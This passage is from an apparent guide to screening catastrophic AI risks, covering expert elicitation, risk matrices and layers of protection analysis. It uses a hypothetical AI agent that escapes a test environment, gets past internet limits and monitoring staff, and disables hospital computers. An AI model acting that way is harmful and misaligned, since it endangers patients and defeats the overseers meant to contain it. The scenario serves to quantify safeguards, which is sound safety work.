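| Very high | Above 1 in 1,000 | Evidence that failure has begun or is likely soon |

The historical rate is the boundary between "Moderate" and "High". Once engineers know that a flaw exists, they only have to judge whether its frequency is probably above or below that rate, which is much easier than estimating a frequency from scratch.

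Copying this table for AI would be a mistake. Its descriptions could be useful, since "a known flaw" and "evidence that failure has begun" also mean something for a model, but its numbers are valid only because so many dams have stood for so long. The Bureau warns that the categories don't suit even levees and canals, which also hold back water. Nobody has a similar record for frontier models, and it isn't clear what to compare them with, since nuclear reactors, computer viruses and new pathogens would all give different rates.

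For levees, the Bureau suggests starting from the frequency of something that people have measured. If a river rises over the top of a levee once in 200 years, and the levee is less likely than that to break before the water reaches the top, then such a break is at least one factor of ten rarer, at 1 in 2,000 per year or below. An AI team can do something similar when the harm already happens without AI. Suppose that criminals without AI would cause a week-long blackout in some country once in 100 years, and that the model multiplies this frequency by *m*. The part to attribute to the model is

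added frequency = 0.01 × (*m* − 1).

If the model makes such attacks 10% more frequent, it adds 1 in 1,000 per year, and if it doubles their frequency, it adds 1 in 100 per year. The team still has to estimate *m*, but any disagreement about it will at least be about how much the model helps attackers.

This works better for some risks than for others. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that experts on cyberattacks can draw on decades of breach reports and lists of known software flaws, while experts on biological attacks have no such database and must reason about attacks that have not occurred. For loss of control over an AI system, there is no pre-AI history to draw on.

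### Asking experts

Without records, a team has to ask experts. One objection is that their answers aren't objective probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with those engineers gave before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, responds that risk managers routinely work with imprecise and contested judgements, and have no alternative when doing nothing is also a choice. That is a good reason to ask experts, but a team still has to work out how far to trust their answers.

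*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 AI risks in three Delphi rounds from September to November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 people. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

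If companies and governments took no new measures, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. "Dangerous capabilities" came out highest, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. With "pragmatic" measures, both fell to 12%, and all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more. To convert a five-year probability *p* into a yearly frequency, a team can use

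λ = −ln(1 − *p*)/5.

For 21.5%, this gives 0.048 per year, or about 1 in 21. The published 95% interval, 16.9% to 26.4%, becomes 1 in 27 to 1 in 16. This narrow range describes only the uncertainty in the panel's average, and it would shrink further if more experts joined, even if none of them knew anything new. Saeri and colleagues report that individual experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were, and they describe the averages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

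The figures are also hard to place on a severity scale. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or an equivalent harm such as the global collapse of democracy. On the ten-band scale, band 7 starts at a million deaths, but band 5 starts at $100 billion. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told the experts to use the highest level that any type of harm reached, so an expert who expected an expensive cyberattack with no deaths could give the same answer as one who expected a pandemic. The risks also overlap, so a team can't add their figures together.

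Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that gave much lower numbers, putting the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. Their own highest figure is 60 to 2,000 times as large. One tournament counted only disasters with at least 800 million deaths, which must explain part of the gap, but nobody knows how much. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may worry more than their peers, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. However, they found their results were within a factor of ten of estimates from forecasting platforms, citing a question about a smaller disaster with 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses.

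Narrower questions make it easier to see why people disagree. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot by SaferAI, a research organisation, in which experts estimated one step of a cyberattack on a large company. The researchers told the experts that a criminal group without AI has a 25% chance of creating the malware it needs. They then showed them five tasks from Cybench, a test of hacking skill. The fastest human team had taken 7 minutes on the easiest task and five and a half hours on the hardest. For each task, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if that task was the hardest their AI model could solve. The experts worked in two groups and revised their estimates after discussion.

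Seven experts answered all the questions, but two had misunderstood them, leaving five usable sets of answers. For the hardest task, the three experts in one group gave final estimates of 70%, 70% and 75%, and the two in the other both gave 38%. The first group thought that many criminals have limited skills and would gain a lot from such a model. The second thought that test puzzles are too tidy to be good evidence about real malware, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. Discussion had brought estimates closer within each group but not between the groups. A team that had consulted only one group would have recorded a narrow range and missed the main disagreement.

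In an order-of-magnitude screening, though, the difference between 38% and 75% is small. The bigger problem is quantities that have no upper limit. In a later study, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, had nine experts estimate every part of one attack scenario. Their answers varied far more on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than on the chance of success, and they varied more as the AI's assumed abilities increased. Suppose that a team's range spans a factor of 10 for the number of criminal groups, a factor of 10 for attempts per group and a factor of 2 for the chance of success. Multiplying all the low ends and all the high ends gives a range that spans a factor of 200. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the width in orders of magnitude is roughly

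√(1² + 1² + 0.3²) ≈ 1.45, or a factor of 28.

The wider range is safer when one belief, such as that the model is very capable, would push all three numbers up together.

The study also used language models to simulate experts for all nine scenarios. The models' estimates were close to the human experts' for probabilities but often lower for quantities, and they showed less uncertainty. A team that uses language models to save time should therefore widen the resulting ranges. Murray and colleagues advise against using any of their exact figures for decisions yet.

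How a team questions experts also affects their estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out SaferAI's approach, uses a four-step question format meant to reduce overconfidence. In its standard form, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess, and finally the probability that the true value falls inside the range. Experts who give their best guess first tend to set too narrow a range around it.

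### The chance that the argument is wrong

Sometimes a team has an argument that a scenario is almost impossible, for example because it needs six unlikely steps. If each has a chance of 1 in 100, the result is 1 in a trillion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should believe such a figure. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. The calculation gives only P(X|A), the chance of disaster if the argument is sound. The chance that matters is

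P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, and that if it is wrong, the chance of disaster in a given year is 1 in 1,000. The second term is then 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000 per year. The total can't be lower than that even if the first term is zero, so on these assumptions no argument can justify a lower figure.

A 1% chance of being wrong looks optimistic for an argument about a new technology. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and papers are retracted only for flaws that people notice. Hospitals get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. Ord and colleagues divide the possible errors in an argument into theory, model and calculation. For an AI scenario, the theory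 might be that an AI system that fails a test lacks the ability being tested, the model might be the chain of six steps, and the calculation might be a spreadsheet. If these have a 95%, 90% and 99% chance of being right, the argument as a whole has an 85% chance.

Physicists have faced the same problem. In a talk about the Large Hadron Collider, Michelangelo Mangano put the odds of a black-hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind that estimate is far larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

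An error could also mean that the true risk is lower, but a figure already close to zero has almost no room to fall and a lot of room to rise. Ord and colleagues also address the worry that no argument could ever be good enough, since every argument might be flawed. They answer that a second, independent argument reduces the problem. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, both fail only 1 time in 10,000, and the limit drops to 1 in 10 million. This calculation requires the arguments to be independent, and two safety arguments that rely on the same test results could both fail because of one bad test.

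The weak point is that P(X|not A) is itself a guess. A team that gives every scenario the same 1 in 1,000 can never set aside a severe one, however absurd. It could invent 1,000 absurd scenarios, put each at 1 in 100,000 a year and conclude that one of them will happen about once a century. A better approach is to apply the limit to a whole class of scenarios and ask, for each class, how surprising the disaster would be if the argument were wrong.

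### Recording a range with an expiry date

The team should write down a range, the evidence behind it and a date after which nobody should use it. With invented numbers, an entry for the grid scenario might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Developer A's current model, per year, before safeguards |
| 90% range | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 |
| Middle of the range | 1 in 100 |
| Evidence | No such attack in two years (below 1.5 per year); rate of attacks without AI; five experts' separate estimates |
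| Main disagreement | How many criminal groups would try |
| Expires | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the model gets an update or new tools, its weights leak, or a related incident occurs |

The entry gets a confidence rating later, when the team decides whether to study the scenario further. If experts disagree for different reasons, as in the malware pilot, keeping both estimates with their reasons is better than recording only the average. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a scale of factors of ten, the average frequency for this entry is about 1 in 38, which is higher than the middle of the range because high values raise the average more than low values lower it.

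The team can choose the expiry date by considering how quickly the frequency might grow. If the frequency doubles every four months, it rises tenfold in about 13 months, and one that starts in the middle of its band crosses the upper edge in about seven. An expiry date three or four months away leaves time to redo the work. The experts' answers in the MIT study date from November 2025 at the latest, two months before the earliest of Anthropic's four incidents. A team using them at the end of 2026 should therefore first ask whether the experts would still give the same answers.

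Conditional estimates last longer. "If a model can solve this task, the group's chance of success is between 38% and 75%" stays useful when a new model comes out, because the team only has to test the model and look up the corresponding estimate. Once models can solve every task in the test, the team should treat the estimate as expired and the scenario as unscreened until it has a harder test.

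## Building and reading the risk matrix

The grid scenario now has a severity of 10 to 100 deaths and a frequency between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 per year. A risk matrix combines the two so the team can compare this scenario with rarer, deadlier ones and with milder, more common ones.

### Drawing the grid

Severity goes across the top, in the ten bands of the severity scale, and frequency goes down the side, also in steps of a factor of ten. The team numbers the frequency bands upwards from the rarest. Each cell's risk level is the sum of its two band numbers. With the first six severity bands, the matrix looks like this:

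| Frequency per year | 1: 1 to 10 deaths | 2: 10 to 100 | 3: 100 to 1,000 | 4: 1,000 to 10,000 | 5: 10,000 to 100,000 | 6: 100,000 to 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6: 1 in 10 to 1 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| 5: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| 4: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 3: 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 2: 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
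| 1: 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The other four columns continue in the same way, up to level 16. The rows stop at 1 in a million because, according to Ord and colleagues, the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is usually greater than any lower figure. A team can put rarer scenarios in the bottom row and add a note.

Expected harm, meaning the average number of deaths per year, is frequency times severity. Multiplying numbers is the same as adding their logarithms:

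log₁₀(expected harm) = log₁₀(frequency) + log₁₀(severity).

One step to the right therefore multiplies expected harm by ten, and one step down divides it by ten. Taking both steps leaves it about the same, so every diagonal from upper left to lower right connects cells with roughly equal expected harm. A cell at level L covers

10^(L − 8) to 10^(L − 6) deaths per year.

Level 6 is 0.01 to 1 death per year, level 7 is 0.1 to 10, and level 8 is 1 to 100. The grid scenario's frequency range covers two cells, at levels 6 and 7.

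Some teams multiply the band numbers instead of adding them, which gives wrong results on these axes. A scenario in frequency band 3 and severity band 4 would score 12, while one in frequency band 1 and severity band 6 would score 6, although both are at level 7. The second would also tie with a scenario in frequency band 2 and severity band 3, which has a hundredth of its expected harm. Multiplication is a serious fault in a catastrophe screening because it understates the importance of rare catastrophes.

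### What the levels can rank

Each cell is a factor of ten wide in both directions, so two scenarios in the same cell can differ in expected harm by up to a factor of 100. Neighbouring levels also overlap in expected harm. For example, a scenario that would kill 90 people and happens once in 120 years is at level 6 and causes an average of 0.75 deaths a year. A scenario that would kill 12 people and happens once in 80 years is at level 7, but it causes an average of only 0.15 deaths a year.

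If the bands are right, scenarios two levels apart cannot be in the wrong order. For example, a level 6 scenario causes at most 1 death a year, which is the minimum for level 8.

The chance that two scenarios in neighbouring levels are ranked in the wrong order depends on where they fall inside their cells. If scenarios fall evenly on the logarithmic scale, each one's position within its level is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The ranking is wrong when the lower scenario's sum exceeds the higher one's by more than 1, which happens 1 time in 24. A gap of one level is therefore decent evidence about which scenario is worse, but not enough to set one aside and keep the other.

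Comparing two scenarios by their risk levels assumes that the team has put both in the correct bands. If one is a single band too high, the gap between them may be off by one level, so scenarios that appear one level apart may be at the same level. The frequencies of catastrophic AI scenarios are often uncertain by several bands, so for many pairs the matrix cannot show which scenario is riskier.

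The matrix works well in the Bureau of Reclamation's dam example. The Bureau plots the buckling gates one band lower than the newly discovered joint on both axes, which puts them two levels below it. For erosion through the foundation, the team could not choose between two neighbouring frequency bands, so it drew the box halfway between them, a level and a half below the joint. The Bureau allows such half steps as long as the box stays the size of a full cell, because moving the box does not make the estimate more precise.

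Narrower bands would sharpen the ranking only if the team could tell which band each scenario belongs in. *A review of qualitative risk assessment in animal health* notes that more categories improve resolution but reduce confidence in the result when data are thin. With bands a factor of three wide, a cell would span a factor of nine in expected harm instead of 100, but the narrower bands would add no information about a frequency known only to within a factor of 100.

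The matrix also shows each scenario individually, so the team has to add up the total separately. Thirty scenarios at level 6 together cause between 0.3 and 30 deaths a year, as much as a scenario at level 7 or 8. The addition is usually easy in dam safety because, according to the Bureau, one or two failure modes tend to be a factor of ten above the rest and account for most of the total. It may be harder in an AI screening with dozens of scenarios at similar levels.

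### The published risk levels for AI

Wisakanto and colleagues provide a ready-made matrix for AI. It combines their six severity levels with nine likelihood levels, which give the chance of an outcome during the whole period of the assessment and not per year. Each combination has a risk level from 0 to 9:

| Likelihood level | Odds | 1+ deaths | 20+ | 700+ | 40,000+ | 3.5 million+ | 500 million+ |
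|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 1 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 7 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 6 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
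| 1 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 0 | 1 in a trillion or rarer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A simple test is to multiply the lower limits of each cell's two bands and see whether higher risk levels have more expected deaths:

| Risk level | Expected deaths over the assessment period, at the lower limits |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01 to 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.2 to 4 |
| 6 | 5 to 350 |
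| 7 | 70 to 5,000 |
| 8 | 4,000 to 500,000 |
| 9 | 350,000 to 50 million |

Higher levels mostly have more expected deaths, but their ranges overlap. For example, a 1 in 100,000 chance of 500 million deaths is at level 7, with 5,000 expected deaths, while a 1 in 10 chance of 40,000 deaths is at level 8, with 4,000.

Giving extra weight to the worst catastrophes would be one good reason to depart from expected deaths, but it cannot explain this table's rankings. A 1 in 10 chance of 700 deaths ranks at level 7, while a 1 in 10,000 chance of 3.5 million deaths ranks at level 6, even though the second scenario is far more severe and has five times the expected deaths. Some improvements also don't lower the risk level. For example, a scenario with 3.5 million deaths stays at level 6 when a developer makes it ten times less likely, moving it from likelihood level 5 to level 4.

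The overlaps are larger than the test suggests because the severity bands are wide. A 1 in 1,100 chance of 450 million deaths is at level 6, and a 1 in 9 chance of 3.6 million deaths is at level 9. The first scenario has about 409,000 expected deaths and the second has 400,000, so the first is slightly worse despite being three levels lower.

No likelihood level covers odds between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion. A scenario that would kill 500 million people has a risk level of 6 if its odds are above this gap and 0 if they are below it. An assessor who puts the chance at 1 in a billion should choose 6, because the expected toll of 0.5 deaths is a tenth of the 5 deaths at the upper edge of the gap but 1,000 times the 0.0005 at the lower edge.

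Some of the examples illustrating the likelihood levels are also wrong. Seven heads in a row, the example for odds of 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, has odds of 1 in 128. Rolling a double six three times running, the example for 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, has odds of 1 in 46,656. Two poker hands seem to be swapped, because a straight flush (about 1 in 70,000) is the example for the more likely band and four of a kind (about 1 in 4,000) for the less likely one. These mistakes matter because assessors use the examples to get a feel for each band. The project's website, PRA for AI, lists among the framework's weaknesses that predefined categories and examples could anchor assessors' thinking.

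The framework is still useful for finding scenarios and recording the reasons behind an estimate. A team can keep those parts and replace the table with a matrix whose bands are all the same width.

### Cox's critique

The best-known critique of risk matrices, Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can give the same rating to very different risks, and sometimes a higher rating to the smaller risk.

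Cox proposed three conditions for a matrix whose cells are green, yellow or red. Eight to Late's *Visualising content and context using issue maps* (2009) explains them briefly:

- **Weak consistency:** every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- **Betweenness:** a small change in the estimates never moves a risk straight from green to red.
- **Consistent colouring:** as far as possible, risks of equal size have the same colour.

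These conditions rule out many designs. For example, a red cell cannot share an edge with a green one, because near that edge some points in the red cell have lower expected harm than some points in the green cell.

The levels in the factor-of-ten matrix can meet the conditions if the team colours along the diagonals and leaves enough yellow. Suppose levels up to 6 are green, level 7 is yellow, and levels from 8 are red. This colouring passes weak consistency, since green stops at 1 death a year and red starts there, but it fails betweenness at the corners. A scenario with 99 deaths once in 101 years is green, and one with 101 deaths once in 99 years is red. If levels 6 and 7 are both yellow, such a small change can no longer move a scenario straight from green to red.

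Cox's most serious finding concerns risks whose frequency falls as their severity rises. For these, a matrix can be "worse than useless", because tossing a coin would rank them better. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain the simplest case, a matrix with two rows and two columns. It rates a risk "high" if both frequency and severity are high, "low" if both are low, and "medium" otherwise. With invented numbers, suppose that "high" severity starts at 50 deaths and "high" frequency at 0.5 per year, and that frequency equals 0.75 minus one-hundredth of the number of deaths:

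| Scenario | Deaths | Frequency per year | Rating | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 0.60 | Medium | 9 |
| B | 35 | 0.40 | Low | 14 |
| C | 60 | 0.15 | Medium | 9 |

The matrix ranks B last although it is the worst. Other numbers on this line would produce the same error, because every "medium" scenario there has fewer expected deaths than every "low" one. The matrix therefore gets all of these comparisons wrong, while random guessing would get about half of them right.

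Vatanpour and colleagues point out that this pattern is expected in practice, since safety work has made the most serious hazards rarer. It probably holds for AI too. Fraud with AI tools is common and rarely deadly, while the catastrophes at the top of the severity scale have never happened.

Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel reviewed risk matrices in papers from the oil and gas industry. According to a summary in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, they found that most of the papers coloured their cells inconsistently, and some red cells had less risk than some yellow ones. They also found that the choice of bands had no scientific basis, and that many engineers took the bands from their company's documents.

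### How far the replies go

Logarithmic axes remove much of the problem. With factor-of-ten bands, scenarios A, B and C fall in a single cell, at level 8, so the matrix doesn't help the team rank them, but it doesn't rank them wrongly either. Logarithmic axes also avoid a difficulty with frequencies near zero. On a linear scale, the bottom row includes frequencies arbitrarily close to zero, so even its cell for enormous disasters contains scenarios with almost no expected harm, and Cox's conditions do not allow that cell to be red. A logarithmic row has a lower limit above zero, so the difficulty returns only if the matrix adds an open-ended row such as "less than 1 in 100,000". A scenario that belongs below the bottom row therefore needs a note instead.

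This matrix can also compare a larger share of scenario pairs. If scenarios fell evenly across the 36 cells shown above, about two-thirds of random pairs would be at least two levels apart, compared with Cox's figure of under 10% for typical matrices. But a real list with many mild, frequent scenarios and a few rare, terrible ones will cluster around one diagonal, where the matrix will mostly produce ties.

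Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's warning on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian records from 1987 to 1996. Their matrix had logarithmic axes because frequencies ranged from less than 1 in a million to 9 in 10. More frequent infections tended to be much less severe (a correlation of −0.81). The matrix correctly ranked all the real infections in the "moderate" category above those in the "low" category, but the "low" category included risks that differed by a factor of 1,000.

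Vatanpour and colleagues produced a wrong ranking only by inventing hazards that fitted the trend in the data. Their matrix rated two of these, with risk scores of about 0.2 and 0.5, as "moderate", but rated a real virus with a score of 3 as "low". The error came from the colours, which the researchers had assigned by judgement. If they had added the band numbers instead, the virus would have scored 7 and the two invented hazards 6 each, so the case is good evidence for colouring along the diagonals. They conclude that matrices should "inform, but not drive" decisions.

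Defenders of matrices also say that critics expect too much of them. The risk consultant Julian Talbot (2018) argues that a matrix keeps a workshop focused, makes priorities more consistent and starts discussions that are sometimes more useful than the rating. Talbot accepts that a matrix can mislead when its users are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda.

Using a matrix only for sorting answers Cox's objection that its categories cannot guide spending. A matrix doesn't show what a remedy costs or how well it works. A cheap fix for a level 7 scenario may save more lives per dollar than an expensive one at level 9, and a team that spent its budget from the top of the matrix down would miss it.

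Neither reply addresses disagreement between assessors. Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, found that people assessing travel and leisure activities gave vastly different ratings to the same hazard, even after long reflection. Much of the difference came from beliefs and worldviews that the assessors seldom stated. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority, calls for unambiguous definitions of each output level, preferably with numbers. Such definitions help when two people mean different things by "high", but they don't resolve a disagreement about how many criminal groups will attack a grid.

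### How people read matrices

Even a well-designed matrix fails if its readers misunderstand it. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments that tested understanding among members of the British public. Participants saw one or two flood risks on a five-by-five scale where each likelihood band was five times the one below. They then answered 18 questions comparing risks, such as which of two measures had reduced a likelihood more.

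In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw one of three matrices or a short text. The average scores out of 18 were 7.6 for a standard matrix, 7.2 for one with square cells, 7.8 for one whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner, and 7.2 for the text. Only the matrix with growing cells did significantly better than the text, and the difference was small.

The second experiment, with 1,273 people, changed the labels. Half the participants saw bands numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Both groups learned that each band was five times the one before. The experiment also varied whether the explanation of each band appeared in a separate legend or next to the bands. The average scores out of 18 were:

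| Format | Explanation of the bands | Labels 1 to 5 | Labels 1 to 625 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard matrix | Legend | 7.6 | 10.3 |
| Standard matrix | On the axes | 7.8 | 10.9 |
| Growing cells | Legend | 7.4 | 10.1 |
| Growing cells | On the axes | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| Text | Legend | 7.2 | 10.9 |
| Text | In the text | 7.1 | 9.2 |

Labels that showed the true steps raised the average score from 7.6 to 10.4, by far the largest effect in either experiment. The benefit remained when the researchers removed the questions that people could answer directly from the new labels. The matrix itself mattered much less, since people given text with the better labels and a legend scored almost as high as those given the best matrix. Even the best group got more than a third of the questions wrong.

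The participants were members of the public looking at one or two abstract risks, so their exact scores are weak evidence of how a trained team would do with fifty AI scenarios. But experts may also misread the axes. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 93% correctly read graphs with ordinary axes, but only 56% correctly read graphs with logarithmic axes.

The result is also a reason to be wary of levels 2 to 12 in the matrix above, which look evenly spaced although each represents ten times the expected harm of the one before. It is safer to print the range of expected deaths in each cell alongside the level. Otherwise a manager may see little difference between scenarios at levels 8 and 10, when their expected harm typically differs by a factor of 100.

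Colour can mislead readers too. *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet from the Winton Centre, the Cambridge group behind the experiments, reports that people tended to favour measures that changed a risk's colour. Highly numerate people showed this bias most. On a screening matrix, it could lead a developer to move one scenario from level 8 (red) to level 7 (yellow) rather than another from level 10 to level 9 (both red). Each measure cuts its scenario's expected harm tenfold, but the second typically prevents about 100 times as many deaths.

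The evidence for this effect is preliminary. Proto, Recchia and colleagues (2023), whom *Color and Risk Evaluation* quotes, did not find it consistently when they looked at measures at different levels of impact. They cautiously suggest leaving out colour when the aim is to inform people, and consider it more suitable for persuading them to act. A team could use a plain matrix while estimating and add colours only after deciding what each one requires people to do.

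### Plotting a scenario with uncertain estimates

A single dot on the matrix hides what the team doesn't know. Suppose that an AI agent gets out of a test environment and disables the computers of a hospital network. The team thinks this would kill between 10 and 1,000 people and would happen between once in 10,000 years and once in 10 years. The scenario then covers a box of six cells:

| Frequency per year | 10 to 100 deaths | 100 to 1,000 deaths |
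|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 6 |

If the organisation acts on scenarios at level 8 and above and sets aside those at level 5 and below, the decision depends on how the team reads the box.

Under a worst-cell rule, the scenario is at level 8 and the organisation acts. This protects against underestimates, and Wisakanto and colleagues use a similar rule. When assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, the framework takes the highest well-supported estimates, then reports the highest risk level in each group of scenarios. But a worst-cell rule penalises assessors for being honest about uncertainty. If every point in the box is equally likely on the logarithmic scale, the hospital scenario has only a 1 in 6 chance of belonging in the worst cell. A team that guessed a narrow range around the middle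 would get a lower level without having better evidence. And if most AI scenarios have wide boxes, most will end up near the top, where the matrix can't help rank them.

Reading the middle of the box avoids this but understates the risk. The middle is 100 deaths once in about 316 years, or 0.3 deaths a year, on the border between levels 6 and 7. If every point in the box is equally likely on the logarithmic scale, the average frequency is once in 69 years and the average toll is 215 deaths. If frequency and toll are also independent, the average is about 3 deaths a year, ten times the figure for the middle. This gap grows as the box gets wider.

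The best rule for screening is to read every cell in the box. If all of them lead to the same decision, the team can make that decision despite its uncertainty. The hospital scenario's cells range from "set aside" to "act", so the team needs to know more and can look for what would shrink the box most. Ruling out the lowest frequency band would remove level 5, so the team could no longer set the scenario aside, while ruling out the higher severity band would remove level 8. Under this rule, a very wide box always gives an unclear answer. The team then needs another way to choose which scenarios to study first, and the average is a better guide for that than the middle.

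The Bureau of Reclamation has each team member make an estimate alone before the discussion. The facilitator then proposes a consensus and asks for objections. If the team cannot agree, it records the whole range with the reasons for each estimate. An AI team that cannot agree should likewise draw its box on the matrix to cover the whole range of estimates.

The team should also cross out combinations that don't make sense. If both estimates depend on the same belief about the model, so that high frequency goes with high severity, the upper-left and lower-right cells become unlikely. Combinations where both are high or both are low then become more likely than they would be with independent estimates, and the average risk rises.

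A box should represent only lack of knowledge. When a cause can lead to outcomes of different sizes, each with its own frequency, the team should plot a separate point for each outcome. In the earlier example of attacks on electricity grids, the three outcomes are at levels 7, 8 and 9, with the rarest at the highest level. A single box around all three would include cells for 100,000 deaths once in 100 years, a combination nobody believes.

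Debating which band is right soon stops being worth the time. Wolters Kluwer suggests that teams spend less time on whether a probability is a 3 or a 4, and more on mapping how accidents could happen and checking that the critical controls are adequate and reliable. For the hospital scenario, this means examining what could stop the agent from reaching the hospital's computers, such as the limits on its internet access and the people who monitor its actions.

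## Giving credit for safeguards with layers of protection analysis

In the hospital scenario, an AI agent has to get past the limits on its internet access, and then past the staff who monitor it, before it can disable any computers. Suppose the limits stop nine attempts in ten, and the staff stop nine in ten of the rest. The harm is then a hundred times rarer than without these safeguards, which moves the scenario down two rows on the matrix. Layers of protection analysis (LOPA) is a way to work out how much of that reduction a team can justify.

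### The calculation

The team takes the frequency of the initiating event, *f*, and multiplies it by the failure probability of each safeguard:

frequency of harm = *f* × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Each *p* is a probability of failure on demand, the chance that the safeguard fails when it is needed. A safeguard that fails 1 time in 10 gets a credit of 10, and one that fails 1 time in 100 gets a credit of 100. Many analysts also multiply by conditional modifiers, which are probabilities unrelated to safeguards, such as the chance that a spill ignites.

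When every number is a power of ten, the team can multiply by counting zeros. If an event happens once in 10 years and two safeguards against it have credits of 10 and 100, the harm happens once in 10,000 years. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, remark that nobody needs software for a "1+1+2=4 calculation". Bridges and Dowell were among the principal authors when the first book on the method was written, and most of their paper is about people using the wrong numbers in the calculation.

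### A petrol tank, worked through

On 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield depot in England. According to the University of Michigan's *Safety Module 2* (2021), the tank's gauge had stopped registering the level, so its alarms did not sound, and a separate high-level switch that should have closed the valve also failed. The vapour exploded, and the fire engulfed 20 large tanks and burned for five days. The accident injured 43 people and killed nobody, but it happened early on a Sunday morning, and Bridges and colleagues think many people could have died on a working day.

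A task group of regulators and fuel companies then published a worked example of LOPA in HSE's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*. The depot in it is imaginary, and the group warned operators not to copy the figures, although several come from published standards and handbooks.

The depot fills the tank from a pipeline once a week. Before each transfer, an operator calculates how much room is left and gets it wrong 1 time in 100. Checks during the transfer miss the mistake 1 time in 10. This gives 52 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.052 dangerous transfers a year. Two alarms remain, one from the tank's gauge and one from a separate float switch. Both depend on someone in the control room responding and stopping the transfer.

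| What has to go wrong | Probability | Frequency so far |
|---|---|---|
| A transfer starts with too much petrol, and nobody notices | | 1 in 19 years |
| The gauge alarm does not stop it | 0.1 | 1 in 190 years |
| The float-switch alarm does not stop it | 0.017 | 1 in 11,000 years |
| Nobody sees or smells the spill in time | 0.4 | 1 in 28,000 years |
| The vapour ignites | 0.3 | 1 in 94,000 years |
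| People are nearby | 0.05 | 1 in 1.9 million years |
| Between 2 and 10 of them die | 0.8 | 1 in 2.4 million years |

Two other causes, a wrongly opened valve and a faulty gauge, bring the total to about 1 in 2 million per year. When the faulty gauge is the cause, the calculation gives no credit for the gauge's own alarm. The task group used a limit of 1 in a million per year for an accident of this severity, so the depot passes.

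Rounding to powers of ten gives almost the same answer for the main cause. The initiating event rounds to 1 in 10 per year, the gauge alarm to 1 in 10, the float switch to 1 in 100, and the last four rows together to 1 in 100. Multiplying them gives 1 in a million per year.

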